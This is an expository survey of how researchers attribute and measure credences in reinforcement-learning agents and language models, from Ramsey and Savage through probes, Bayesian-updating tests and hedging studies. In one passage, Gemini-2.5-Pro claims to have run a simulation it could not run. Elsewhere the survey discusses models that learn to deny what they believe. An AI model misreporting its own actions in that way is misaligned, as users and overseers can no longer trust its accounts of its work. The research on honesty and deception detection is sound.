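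Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about desires, but it also matters for beliefs, because an agent's planner has to account for its false beliefs too. An observer who doesn't know which planner an agent has can't distinguish a false belief from a strange desire or a mistake in reasoning. People often agree about each other's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone. They suggest building such assumptions into methods for inferring preferences. It is less clear which assumptions to build in for an AI system trained unlike any person.

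### Tests on a limited number of choices

A more modest question is whether any credences and utilities at all could explain an agent's choices. Savage's axioms concern preferences between all conceivable acts, and nobody can collect all of those preferences. Andrews proposes tests that need only a limited number of answers from a language model and no answer key.

The simplest method applies de Finetti's theorem to the probabilities that a model states for related events. A computer searches for the set of bets against the model with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake, counting a ticket that returns a dollar as a one-dollar stake. This profit is zero for a coherent agent and one cent for the agent with credences of 0.51 in both an event and its negation.

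The next test, based on a theorem of Sydney Afriat, concerns preferences without uncertainty. Suppose a shopper spends $4 on two apples when apples cost $2 and pears $1. When the prices are reversed, she spends $4 on two pears. Each time, she could have bought the other pair for half the money, so no utility function on which more fruit is better can explain both choices. She scores 0.5 on the usual index of consistency, where a fully consistent shopper scores 1.

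A third test, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, covers credences and utilities together. An agent divides its budget between tickets that pay a dollar if it rains and tickets that pay a dollar if it stays dry, then does so again at different prices. If it buys more rain tickets and fewer dry tickets when rain tickets become relatively more expensive, no fixed credence in rain can explain its choices, unless it likes risk for its own sake.

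An agent that passes the test may still have any of several credences. Suppose it buys equal numbers of both tickets when rain tickets cost 20 cents and dry tickets cost 80. If a dollar is worth the same to it in either weather, its credence in rain should be about 0.2. If a dollar is worth four times as much to it on dry days, the same purchase fits a credence of 0.5. Echenique and Saito's version of the test allows utilities to vary with the state, but an agent that passes it could have either credence.

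Andrews found no published test of this joint kind on language models. In earlier shopping tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which has long since been replaced, the consistency index averaged above 0.997, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Those tests involved only two goods and few budgets, so the model had few chances to make inconsistent choices. Even a perfectly coherent model could have absurd credences and terrible goals. Andrews also recommends giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers in one role, such as weather forecaster, should agree with its answers in another.

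### What a learned value leaves out

Reinforcement learning is the general name for training an agent on reward, and many agents trained in this way learn action values. The value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action in its present situation. For a choice with no later consequences, a common rule for learning it is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

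Suppose one lever pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, and another pays 5 every time. With a small learning rate, the value of the first lever will hover around 5, and the value of the second will settle at 5. If the agent stores nothing else, it has no record of the difference. With Olga and Pavel, the observer couldn't separate credence from utility. Here the agent has never separated them, and there may be no fact about how confident it is that the first lever will pay. (Some algorithms learn the whole spread of rewards instead of the average, and an agent of that kind could tell the levers apart.)

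A model-free agent learns only values or habits of action, while a model-based agent also learns what each action leads to. A model-based agent might store a probability of 0.5 and a payoff of 10 separately and multiply them when choosing. Its stored probabilities are a world model, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators. Language models raise a similar question, although reward training usually changes their token probabilities directly. A later section describes how this affects their confidence.

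### Changing a payoff after training

Psychologists developed a test that can distinguish the two kinds of agent. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson described experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then fed the rats the same food away from the lever and made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, even though they received no food from which they could learn anything new about pressing. They had apparently learned which food the lever produced, not just that pressing was good.

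An observer can try the same thing on an artificial agent. The left door has cheese behind it half the time and nothing otherwise, and the right door always has a biscuit. The cheese is worth 10 and the biscuit 4. The trained agent goes left, because the left door is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The observer then lets the agent learn, away from the doors, that cheese is worth only 2. An agent with a world model works out that the left door is now worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and goes right at once. An agent that stores only action values keeps going left until experience brings the left door's stored value below 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about three visits on average.

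An observer can measure an agent's credence with a finer version of the test, which replaces the cheese with a pile of biscuits. An agent with a credence of 0.5 that the food is behind the left door should go left once the pile contains more than two biscuits, and an agent with a credence of 0.25 only once it contains more than four. Halving the value of the cheese would not distinguish these agents if the first valued the cheese at 10 and the second at 20, because both would see the value of the left door fall from 5 to 2.5. The biscuit test works if two biscuits are worth twice as much as one, and if a biscuit is worth the same behind either door. The second condition is the assumption about utilities that Savage's theorem needed.

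Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. An agent that keeps going left may not have registered the change, or may have a world model it doesn't use. But passing doesn't show that the agent has a full world model. Some agents store how often each action eventually leads to each place, but not the steps in between, so they adjust at once to a new payoff but not when the observer moves a wall.

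### Credences about hidden states

An agent can also be uncertain about where it is now. A robot in a corridor of identical doors has to estimate which door it has reached. Ideally, it assigns a probability to each door and updates the probabilities after every step.

Two older studies found that reward training can produce something like this even when the training doesn't target it. Mikulik and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on prediction tasks and on gambling machines with unknown odds. The networks behaved like ideal agents that update their probabilities exactly, and each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other's internal workings. Lambrechts and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks to estimate action values in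 surroundings they could only partly observe. As training went on, the networks' memory carried more information about the correct probabilities of the hidden features that mattered for reward, and less about those that didn't.

An agent trained only to estimate values may still encode probabilities about its present situation. The evidence comes from small networks in simple environments, where researchers could calculate the ideal probabilities and compare them with what the networks encoded. Nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities for most of what a large agent deals with.

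### When an agent must have a world model

An agent that adjusts to one changed payoff may have learned a rule from similar changes in training. The more new goals the agent can handle, the harder it is to distinguish such a rule from a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned a world model, and that an observer can recover it from the agent's choices.

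The agent receives a goal and then acts. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

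The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with a probability the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the gate open at most k times in 20 pulls, or press a blue button and then have the gate open more than k times. If the true probability is 0.35, an ideal agent presses blue for every k up to 6 and red for every k from 7 up. The observer can estimate the probability at about 7/20 from the value of k at which the agent switches, without looking inside the agent.

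This resembles Ramsey's method, but with the utilities fixed in advance. Success counts the same whichever button the agent presses, so its choice can only reflect which alternative is more likely to succeed. For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to P. With P = 0.01 and 101 steps, it can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen at all.

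The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of that kind can make the same choices whatever the probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows only that their behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that they use the model to plan.

The theorem requires an agent to do reasonably well at every goal, and few real agents do. Richens and colleagues therefore also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

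Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could toss a coin between red and blue every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also drops the requirement that the agent sees which state it is in, but only for goals about the true hidden states. An agent might achieve such a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can succeed without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, every state looks the same to it.

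The method recovers how the environment really works, and the agent's competence justifies treating this as something the agent has learned. Savage's theorem, by contrast, assigns beliefs to an agent without requiring them to be true. Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They also describe a way to recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken, probabilities. If the observer assumes that the agent has a world model and acts nearly as well as possible according to it, the observer can use the same questions to recover that model, with the same limit on the error. The observer must also assume that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. If the agent secretly prefers blue buttons, it will keep pressing blue after red becomes the better choice, and the observer will overestimate its credence that the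 gate will open.

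## What is a language model's credence, and how is it measured?

Ramsey and Savage treated an agent as something they could observe only from outside, but a researcher can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question a hundred times, or read the values inside the network. Researchers often use these methods to report how confident a model is in a claim. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about these reports: that researchers mean them literally, that models plausibly have credences although the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models have credences, the methods used to measure them may be so unreliable that the reports are generally false.

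Keeling and Street argue that "the model is 75% confident" is meant literally, and they reject two readings of it as shorthand. The first is that it stands for a token probability, but researchers attribute to models confidence about far more than which text comes next. The second is that it stands for any useful number that engineers can attach to a model's answers as a warning. Keeling and Street reject this because the researchers who develop these measurements typically say they want models to be honest about their own confidence. They quote a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. For example, a model that had learned to write like a careful doctor could say 70% wherever she would, even if nothing in the model corresponded to being 70% sure. Lin and colleagues count this as a kind of dishonesty, which makes sense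 only if the model could have a confidence of its own to misreport.

### Can a language model believe anything?

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, whatever happens inside it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, contrast this view with the idea that a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written without believing any of it. A model can invent a name for something new and use the name to refer to it. Beliefs and intentions would explain this simply, whereas it is hard to see how a library could do it. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent.

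An interpretationist who wants to attribute credences to a model faces the previous section's problem that many pairs of credences and utilities explain the same choices equally well. Keeling and Street think that researchers mean something stronger by a credence, namely a state inside the model that helps cause its answers, as a person's confidence does. On that reading, behaviour is only evidence of the credence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions for representing the world under several philosophical theories, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act.

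Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's answers lack literal meaning because words have it only if certain intentions lie behind them, and models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a reply of "75%" does not report anything. Others, such as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, have argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses the goal of a process with the means it uses. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth because it helped them do so. A model trained to predict sequences could likewise come to track the truth because it helps with prediction.

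Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a different reason to doubt that language models have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A model trained only to predict text may represent the world, but its representations need only help it predict text, and simple, false ones might do that better than true ones. On this argument, they are not beliefs. If human judges reward truthful answers in later training, truth becomes part of the representations' purpose, and they may become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that this part of the argument is weaker, because judges can reward only what they think is true.

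*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes as a working hypothesis that models sometimes have beliefs in a lean sense. In this sense, a state counts as a belief because of what it does or represents, though it lacks the richness of a human belief.

Keeling and Street argue for credences on the grounds that credences might best explain what models can do. A model can move around a simulated space with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead succeed by using statistical patterns in language, which they don't think anyone has ruled out. Even if the model has beliefs about the layout, they could be yes-or-no beliefs rather than credences.

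Suppose a model does have some credence in the true claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers have four main ways of trying to measure it.

### Asking for a number

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask it, "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" If the model replies "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75.

The model produces its reply by computing token probabilities and sampling from them, so it might have replied "90%" another time. Keeling and Street conclude that no single reply can directly indicate a credence. A hundred replies would be better evidence. If most are between 93% and 97%, and 95% is the most common, the model is plausibly about 95% sure. A person's reports would vary similarly.

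But a stable number could still reflect learned phrasing rather than the model's credence. The model may have learned what people usually say about well-known films, or what a modest assistant is supposed to say, and either would make its replies consistent. Verbal confidence and token probabilities also measure different things, as a later section explains.

Economists encourage people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to a proper scoring rule. Under one such rule, the Brier score, someone who reports a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose credence is 0.75 expects about 81 cents from reporting 0.75 but only 75 cents from reporting 1, so exaggerating lowers her expected payment. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a researcher can promise a model the same payments but can't make them,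 and that it isn't clear a model would care about money. Developers can use such a score as a reward in training, but the training may change the credence they wanted to measure.

### Counting the answers

A researcher can estimate a model's credence without asking how confident it is, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Suppose she asks "Who directed *Fight Club*?" in a hundred separate conversations. If the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times, she infers a credence of about 0.95 in that answer. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, she infers a credence of about 0.40 in Fincher. An advantage of this method is that she can count "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" as the same answer.

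The counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One of them, the temperature T, divides each token's raw score x in the softmax formula:

probability of token k = exp(x_k / T) / sum over all tokens i of exp(x_i / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "David" a probability of 0.8 and "Quentin" 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33, although the network itself stays the same. Another common setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. With top-p at 0.5, the model would answer "David" every time.

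Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature that the developers used in training, usually 1, and letting the model draw from all its tokens, so that the counts of its answers reflect the probabilities it learned. But they say we still lack a reason to think that those counts reveal credences. If a person wanted to be right as often as possible and had a credence of 0.40 in Fincher, 0.35 in Coppola and 0.25 in Tarantino, they would say "Fincher" every time. Counting works only if a model varies its answers in proportion to its credences, and nobody has shown why a model would do that.

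When the answer is a single token, the fraction of trials that produce it approaches that token's probability as the number of trials grows. The researcher could therefore read the probability directly instead of running the trials.

### Reading the probability of "True"

In a third method, the researcher gives the model the prompt "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" If the model assigns the token "True" a probability of 0.75, the researcher records a credence of 0.75.

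To measure a model's credence in a claim, a researcher has to ask the model a question, because the probability of the sentence stating the claim doesn't measure credence. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. In Keeling and Street's example, a passage of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014, whether the passage is true or false. A short falsehood that people often repeat can be far more probable as text than a long, obscure truth. Two sentences with the same meaning should get the same credence, regardless of their length or how often people write them.

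Asking for "True" or "Yes" brings what the sentence says back in, but a formula still has to turn the answer into a credence. Suppose a researcher asks "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model's probabilities for the next token are these:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Sure", "Absolutely" and similar | 0.10 |
| "No" and similar | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.08 |

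Reading off "Yes" alone gives 0.60, which ignores the other ways of agreeing. Adding those gives 0.70. But this is still too low, because some of the remaining probability belongs to words that have nothing to do with the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore compare only agreement and disagreement:

credence = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

For *Fight Club* this gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. A researcher can apply this method to any claim without changing the model. She can approximate the result using only "Yes" and "No", which here gives 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86.

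Keeling and Street reject this formula. They accept that it can ignore irrelevant words like "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the claim. They can't see how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", since each is already a measure of confidence on its own scale. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such words on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model that says "I am certain" has a high credence. This would be circular if the phrase had helped to set the credence.

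Models can also give different probabilities of "Yes" to two wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight ..." A formula that relies on only one wording therefore depends on an arbitrary choice.

This dispute is partly about what the formula is for. Hofweber and colleagues offer a definition of credence for models, while Keeling and Street want a measurement of something that exists independently of the definition. The difference matters if a model believes that Fincher directed the film but has learned to deny it, because the formula then gives a credence near 0. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their credence captures only "revealed belief" and won't work for models that have learned to lie. Their definition therefore leaves out the case in which someone checking a model's honesty would most want to know its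 credence.

### Training a probe

A model that lies about Fincher may still represent the truth in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A probe is a separate, usually small, program meant to extract this information from the activations. A researcher gives the model many sentences she knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". For each one, she records the activations at some layer, often those for the last token. She then trains the probe to separate the true sentences from the false ones using only their activations. Finally, she gives the model "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and reads the probe's output.

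In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that reached high accuracy in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes therefore weren't detecting truth. Perhaps they had learned to detect that words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, which they do in both the original sentence and its negation.

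Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: where we would expect the model to know the answer, what we read from the representation should mostly be true.
- Coherence: the readings should be logically consistent, should survive rewording, and should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
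- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work for cities, numbers, people and other subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation, as an agent relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

Accuracy is not enough, because researchers have to train and test a probe on settled facts, and many other properties go along with truth on such facts. A probe might be detecting that a claim is easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe it. Testing for coherence doesn't require an answer key. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both that the number is even and that it is odd. However, what most Westerners believe is roughly coherent too, so a probe that detects it could also pass this test. The evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein review is weakly against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark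 found that even for sentences about cities, the pattern that separated true from false seemed to differ between positive and negative statements.

A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation as a belief by altering the model's activations and observing how its output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry, and the researcher then shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. But what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals. For example, a truthful model and a deceptive one would say different things, even though both would benefit from true beliefs.

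Herrmann and Levinstein looked for beliefs in the model's internals partly because they thought its behaviour was too limited to reveal stable ones. That was more reasonable for the chatbots of 2024 than for systems that run code and design experiments. It is also difficult to measure a credence with a probe. If a probe outputs 0.9 for the sentence about Fincher, that is the probe's estimate, fitted to the researcher's labels, of how likely a sentence with such activations is to be true. A probe trained on different sentences might output 0.7 for the same activations, even though the model was no less confident.

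### Do the numbers obey the laws of probability?

Andrews's check, whether a model's probabilities for related events fit together, works for numbers from any of these methods, and other researchers have run similar checks. In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths tested four language models, which newer ones have since replaced, with combinations of probabilities that should come to zero. For any events A and B, for instance:

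P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If a model gives 0.6 to rain, 0.5 to wind, 0.4 to both and 0.8 to at least one of them, the first two probabilities minus the last two equal −0.1, whereas coherent probabilities would give 0. The models' judgements were often incoherent, and their errors followed patterns similar to people's. When the models were asked about one event many times, their answers also varied as people's do, most widely for probabilities near the middle of the scale.

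Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether three newer models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, followed three rules when giving probabilities for future events, with ten scenarios for each rule. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, a more demanding event can't be more probable than a less demanding one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date and an 80% chance that it would control at least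 75%.

When Filbry and colleagues asked the questions in a single chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B-it. The models can evidently apply the rules, and Filbry and colleagues suggest that they lack a persistent shared representation of the events across chats. The figure for separate chats probably overstates the problem, because the researchers counted even small deviations as violations, and answers that vary by a few points will rarely add up to exactly 100%. The figure for single chats may understate it, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% can subtract it from 100% to get the other answer, and this doesn't show that it had a settled credence before the first question. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) also found that the order of the questions substantially affected the probabilities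 that two models reported.

Other tests examine how credences change over time. Under Bayes' rule, an agent should multiply its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure how far models depart from this rule, a quantity they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen and Jörke's team asked models for their initial probabilities over four fixed hypotheses and for the probability of the evidence under each, multiplied the two, and compared the result with the probabilities the models reported after the evidence.

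Suppose a model assigns a 0.5 probability to a patient having flu, and puts the probability of fever at 0.9 with flu and 0.3 without it. If the model is then told that the patient has a fever, its credence in flu should rise to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75, by Bayes' rule. An answer of 0.9 would be inconsistent with the probabilities it gave earlier.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways for models to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own figures, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that those figures are inaccurate. In the flu case, for example, if only 5% of patients without flu have a fever, the correct answer is about 0.95, and the model's answer of 0.9 is closer to it than the 0.75 that follows from its own figures.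 The model's final judgement may then be a better guide to what it has learned about flu than the separate figures it gave. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) similarly reports that, in tests with biased coins, models updated broadly as they should and their errors came mainly from poor starting probabilities.

Size and reasoning both help language models update their credences in line with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models from five families updated more consistently. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results, and gave them all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Five models, including Gemma-4-31B-it and Phi-4, did badly when they had to answer immediately. Three of the five could also write out their reasoning first, and they came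 close to the exact answer when they did.

In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini-2.5-Pro without a code-running tool described running a simulation it could not run. It then gave one protein a probability of 0.85, when the correct figure was 0.26. With the tool, it answered 0.27. A number that a model calculates or makes up may reflect its mathematical ability more than any credence it held beforehand.

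### What incoherence shows

An agent with incoherent credences could be more accurate without learning anything. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 both in a claim and in its negation. Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whereas with credences of 0.5 in each they would add up to 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever is true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent, just as a person ought to be.

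A model whose probabilities are incoherent may still have credences. People's judgements also break the laws of probability, but hardly anyone concludes that people have no degrees of confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make the idea of belief useful. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that predicts the next word is guaranteed to give incoherent probabilities, and so is open to a Dutch book. If that is right, these models, like people, are not ideally rational, but they may still have credences.

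Models have a source of incoherence that people don't. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn from a world that contains no contradictions, while a model learns from text that is full of them. A model that contradicts itself may therefore be reasoning badly or accurately reproducing its training text. In related experiments on a model they trained from scratch, the model's probabilities seemed to reflect how incoherent the training data was.

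When a model's reported probabilities are incoherent, the reports may be inaccurate or the model's credences may themselves be incoherent. Asked in separate chats, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. These add up to 123%, so if the model's credences are coherent, at least one report is off by 11.5 points or more. One response is to treat each report as a noisy sign of a single latent belief and estimate that belief from many outputs, as a later section describes. But *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can really hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. If the model does, both figures could be accurate reports.

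## Do a model's flat assertions match its confidence?

Language models mostly answer in flat statements, such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", without giving a probability. If a flat statement expresses an outright belief, and an outright belief is a credence above some threshold, a model should make flat statements only when it is fairly confident. Researchers can check this by comparing how firmly a model words a claim with a separate measure of its confidence, usually how often it repeats the claim when asked again.

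### Scoring a hedge

Gal Yona and colleagues devised a score for this comparison in 2024, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses it with small changes. An answer counts as faithful if its wording matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

To score an answer, a second language model splits it into separate claims and gives each a decisiveness from 0 to 1, according to how certain the wording sounds. The researchers also put the original question to the first model many more times. Its confidence in a claim is the share of these new answers that don't contradict it. Then:

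faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932, and Bradfield possibly designed it." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1, and 18 of 20 new answers are consistent with it, so the gap is 0.1. The second has a decisiveness of about 0.5, and only 6 of the 20 are consistent with it, so the gap is 0.2. The answer scores 0.85, but would have scored 0.6 without "possibly". A new answer that doesn't mention the designer counts as consistent with the second claim, which could inflate a model's confidence in long answers. However, nearly all the answers Eikema and colleagues used for training made only one claim.

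Averaging over all questions would give a misleadingly high score to a model that never hedges but rarely changes its answer. The researchers therefore sort the answers into ten bands of confidence, average the scores within each band, and then average the ten results. A model that states everything flatly gets about 0.5, because its score in each band equals its confidence in that band.

Eikema and colleagues tested three small open models, Tülu3 8B and the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo2, on hard factual questions. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53, almost the same as a model that never hedges. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. The models may outright believe claims in which they have little confidence, but it seems more likely that their flat statements are a poor sign of what they believe, since the standard prompt encouraged short answers,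 which leave little room for hedging.

Eikema and colleagues then trained the models to hedge. For each of 5,654 questions, they sampled ten answers from the model and estimated its confidence in each answer by how well it agreed with the other nine. A separate model rewrote each answer with a matching hedge, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 or "very likely" for one between 0.80 and 0.90. They then trained the original model to produce the rewritten answers. This method needs no answer key because the hedges depend only on how well the model's answers agree with each other.

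On new questions, Tülu3 8B scored 0.71, OLMo2 7B 0.79 and OLMo2 13B 0.78. The largest model did nearly as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Building the hedge into the answer worked better than adding a separate sentence such as "It is likely" after it.

OLMo2 13B's score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 or so that the formula gives a model that adds "possibly" to everything. But OLMo2 13B varied its hedges, attaching "impossible" to about a third of its answers, "likely" to 6% and "certain" to 2%. If it had attached those same hedges at random, it would have scored roughly 0.63, so its hedges tracked its confidence to some extent.

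The trained models also give some odd answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, OLMo2 13B replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. A person who said this would be denying that Elsley directed the film while offering him as a best guess. Before the training, the same model flatly named a different director, and a reader could not have told that the answer was a guess.

By this standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should state it flatly, so faithful hedging does not prevent confident mistakes. The method also assumes that repeated answers reveal a model's credences, an assumption that Keeling and Street doubt.

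### What number is "possible"?

Eikema and colleagues took the ranges for their hedges from research on human readers, but a model might use the words differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, ten times per expression, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

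The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others near 50%.

For most of the other words, the models' numbers were higher than people's. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore assume a lower risk than the model's number for that word. The gap may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for this was weak. The human studies are much older than the models, and people may use some of the words differently now.

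Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave the model a probability, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word or phrase stood for. A model that always answered 50 to the second query would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
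| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

GPT-5.5 could put a numerical confidence level into words and then recover the number from those words fairly well, but the numbers Mistral-7B recovered had no statistically detectable relationship to the ones it started with. Although newer models have since replaced the best of those tested, this gap between large and small models matters to anyone interpreting a model's hedges.

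Some strange answers came from misunderstanding the task. When gpt-oss-20b had to explain its number for "almost certain", it once answered 1 because it had estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. The meaning a model gives a word can also depend on the statement the word accompanies. Belem and colleagues, whom Petridis and colleagues cite, found that models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they believed than one they disbelieved. People do this too, but much less.

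### Stated odds and predicted outcomes

A model can also state the right probability and then write as if it were something else. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, tested this with two fair dice. They asked a model a multiple-choice question about the probability that the dice add up to 7, which is 1/6. They also gave it a description of the same roll that stopped just before the total, and read the token probabilities for "2" through "12". A model that used the correct odds when writing would give "7" a probability of 1/6, or at least make it the most likely total.

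For the final version of the study, published in 2026, the same team tested ten newer open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B and phi-4. The models mostly answered the multiple-choice questions correctly but often favoured an unlikely outcome when completing the text. With a single die, Llama-3.3-70B gave the six faces nearly equal probabilities. When the text mentioned an earlier roll, its predictions shifted towards repeating or avoiding that result, though one roll doesn't affect the next. Every model predicted the correct result when a clue such as "even and smaller than 3" left only one possibility, but the models often favoured the wrong result when several remained.

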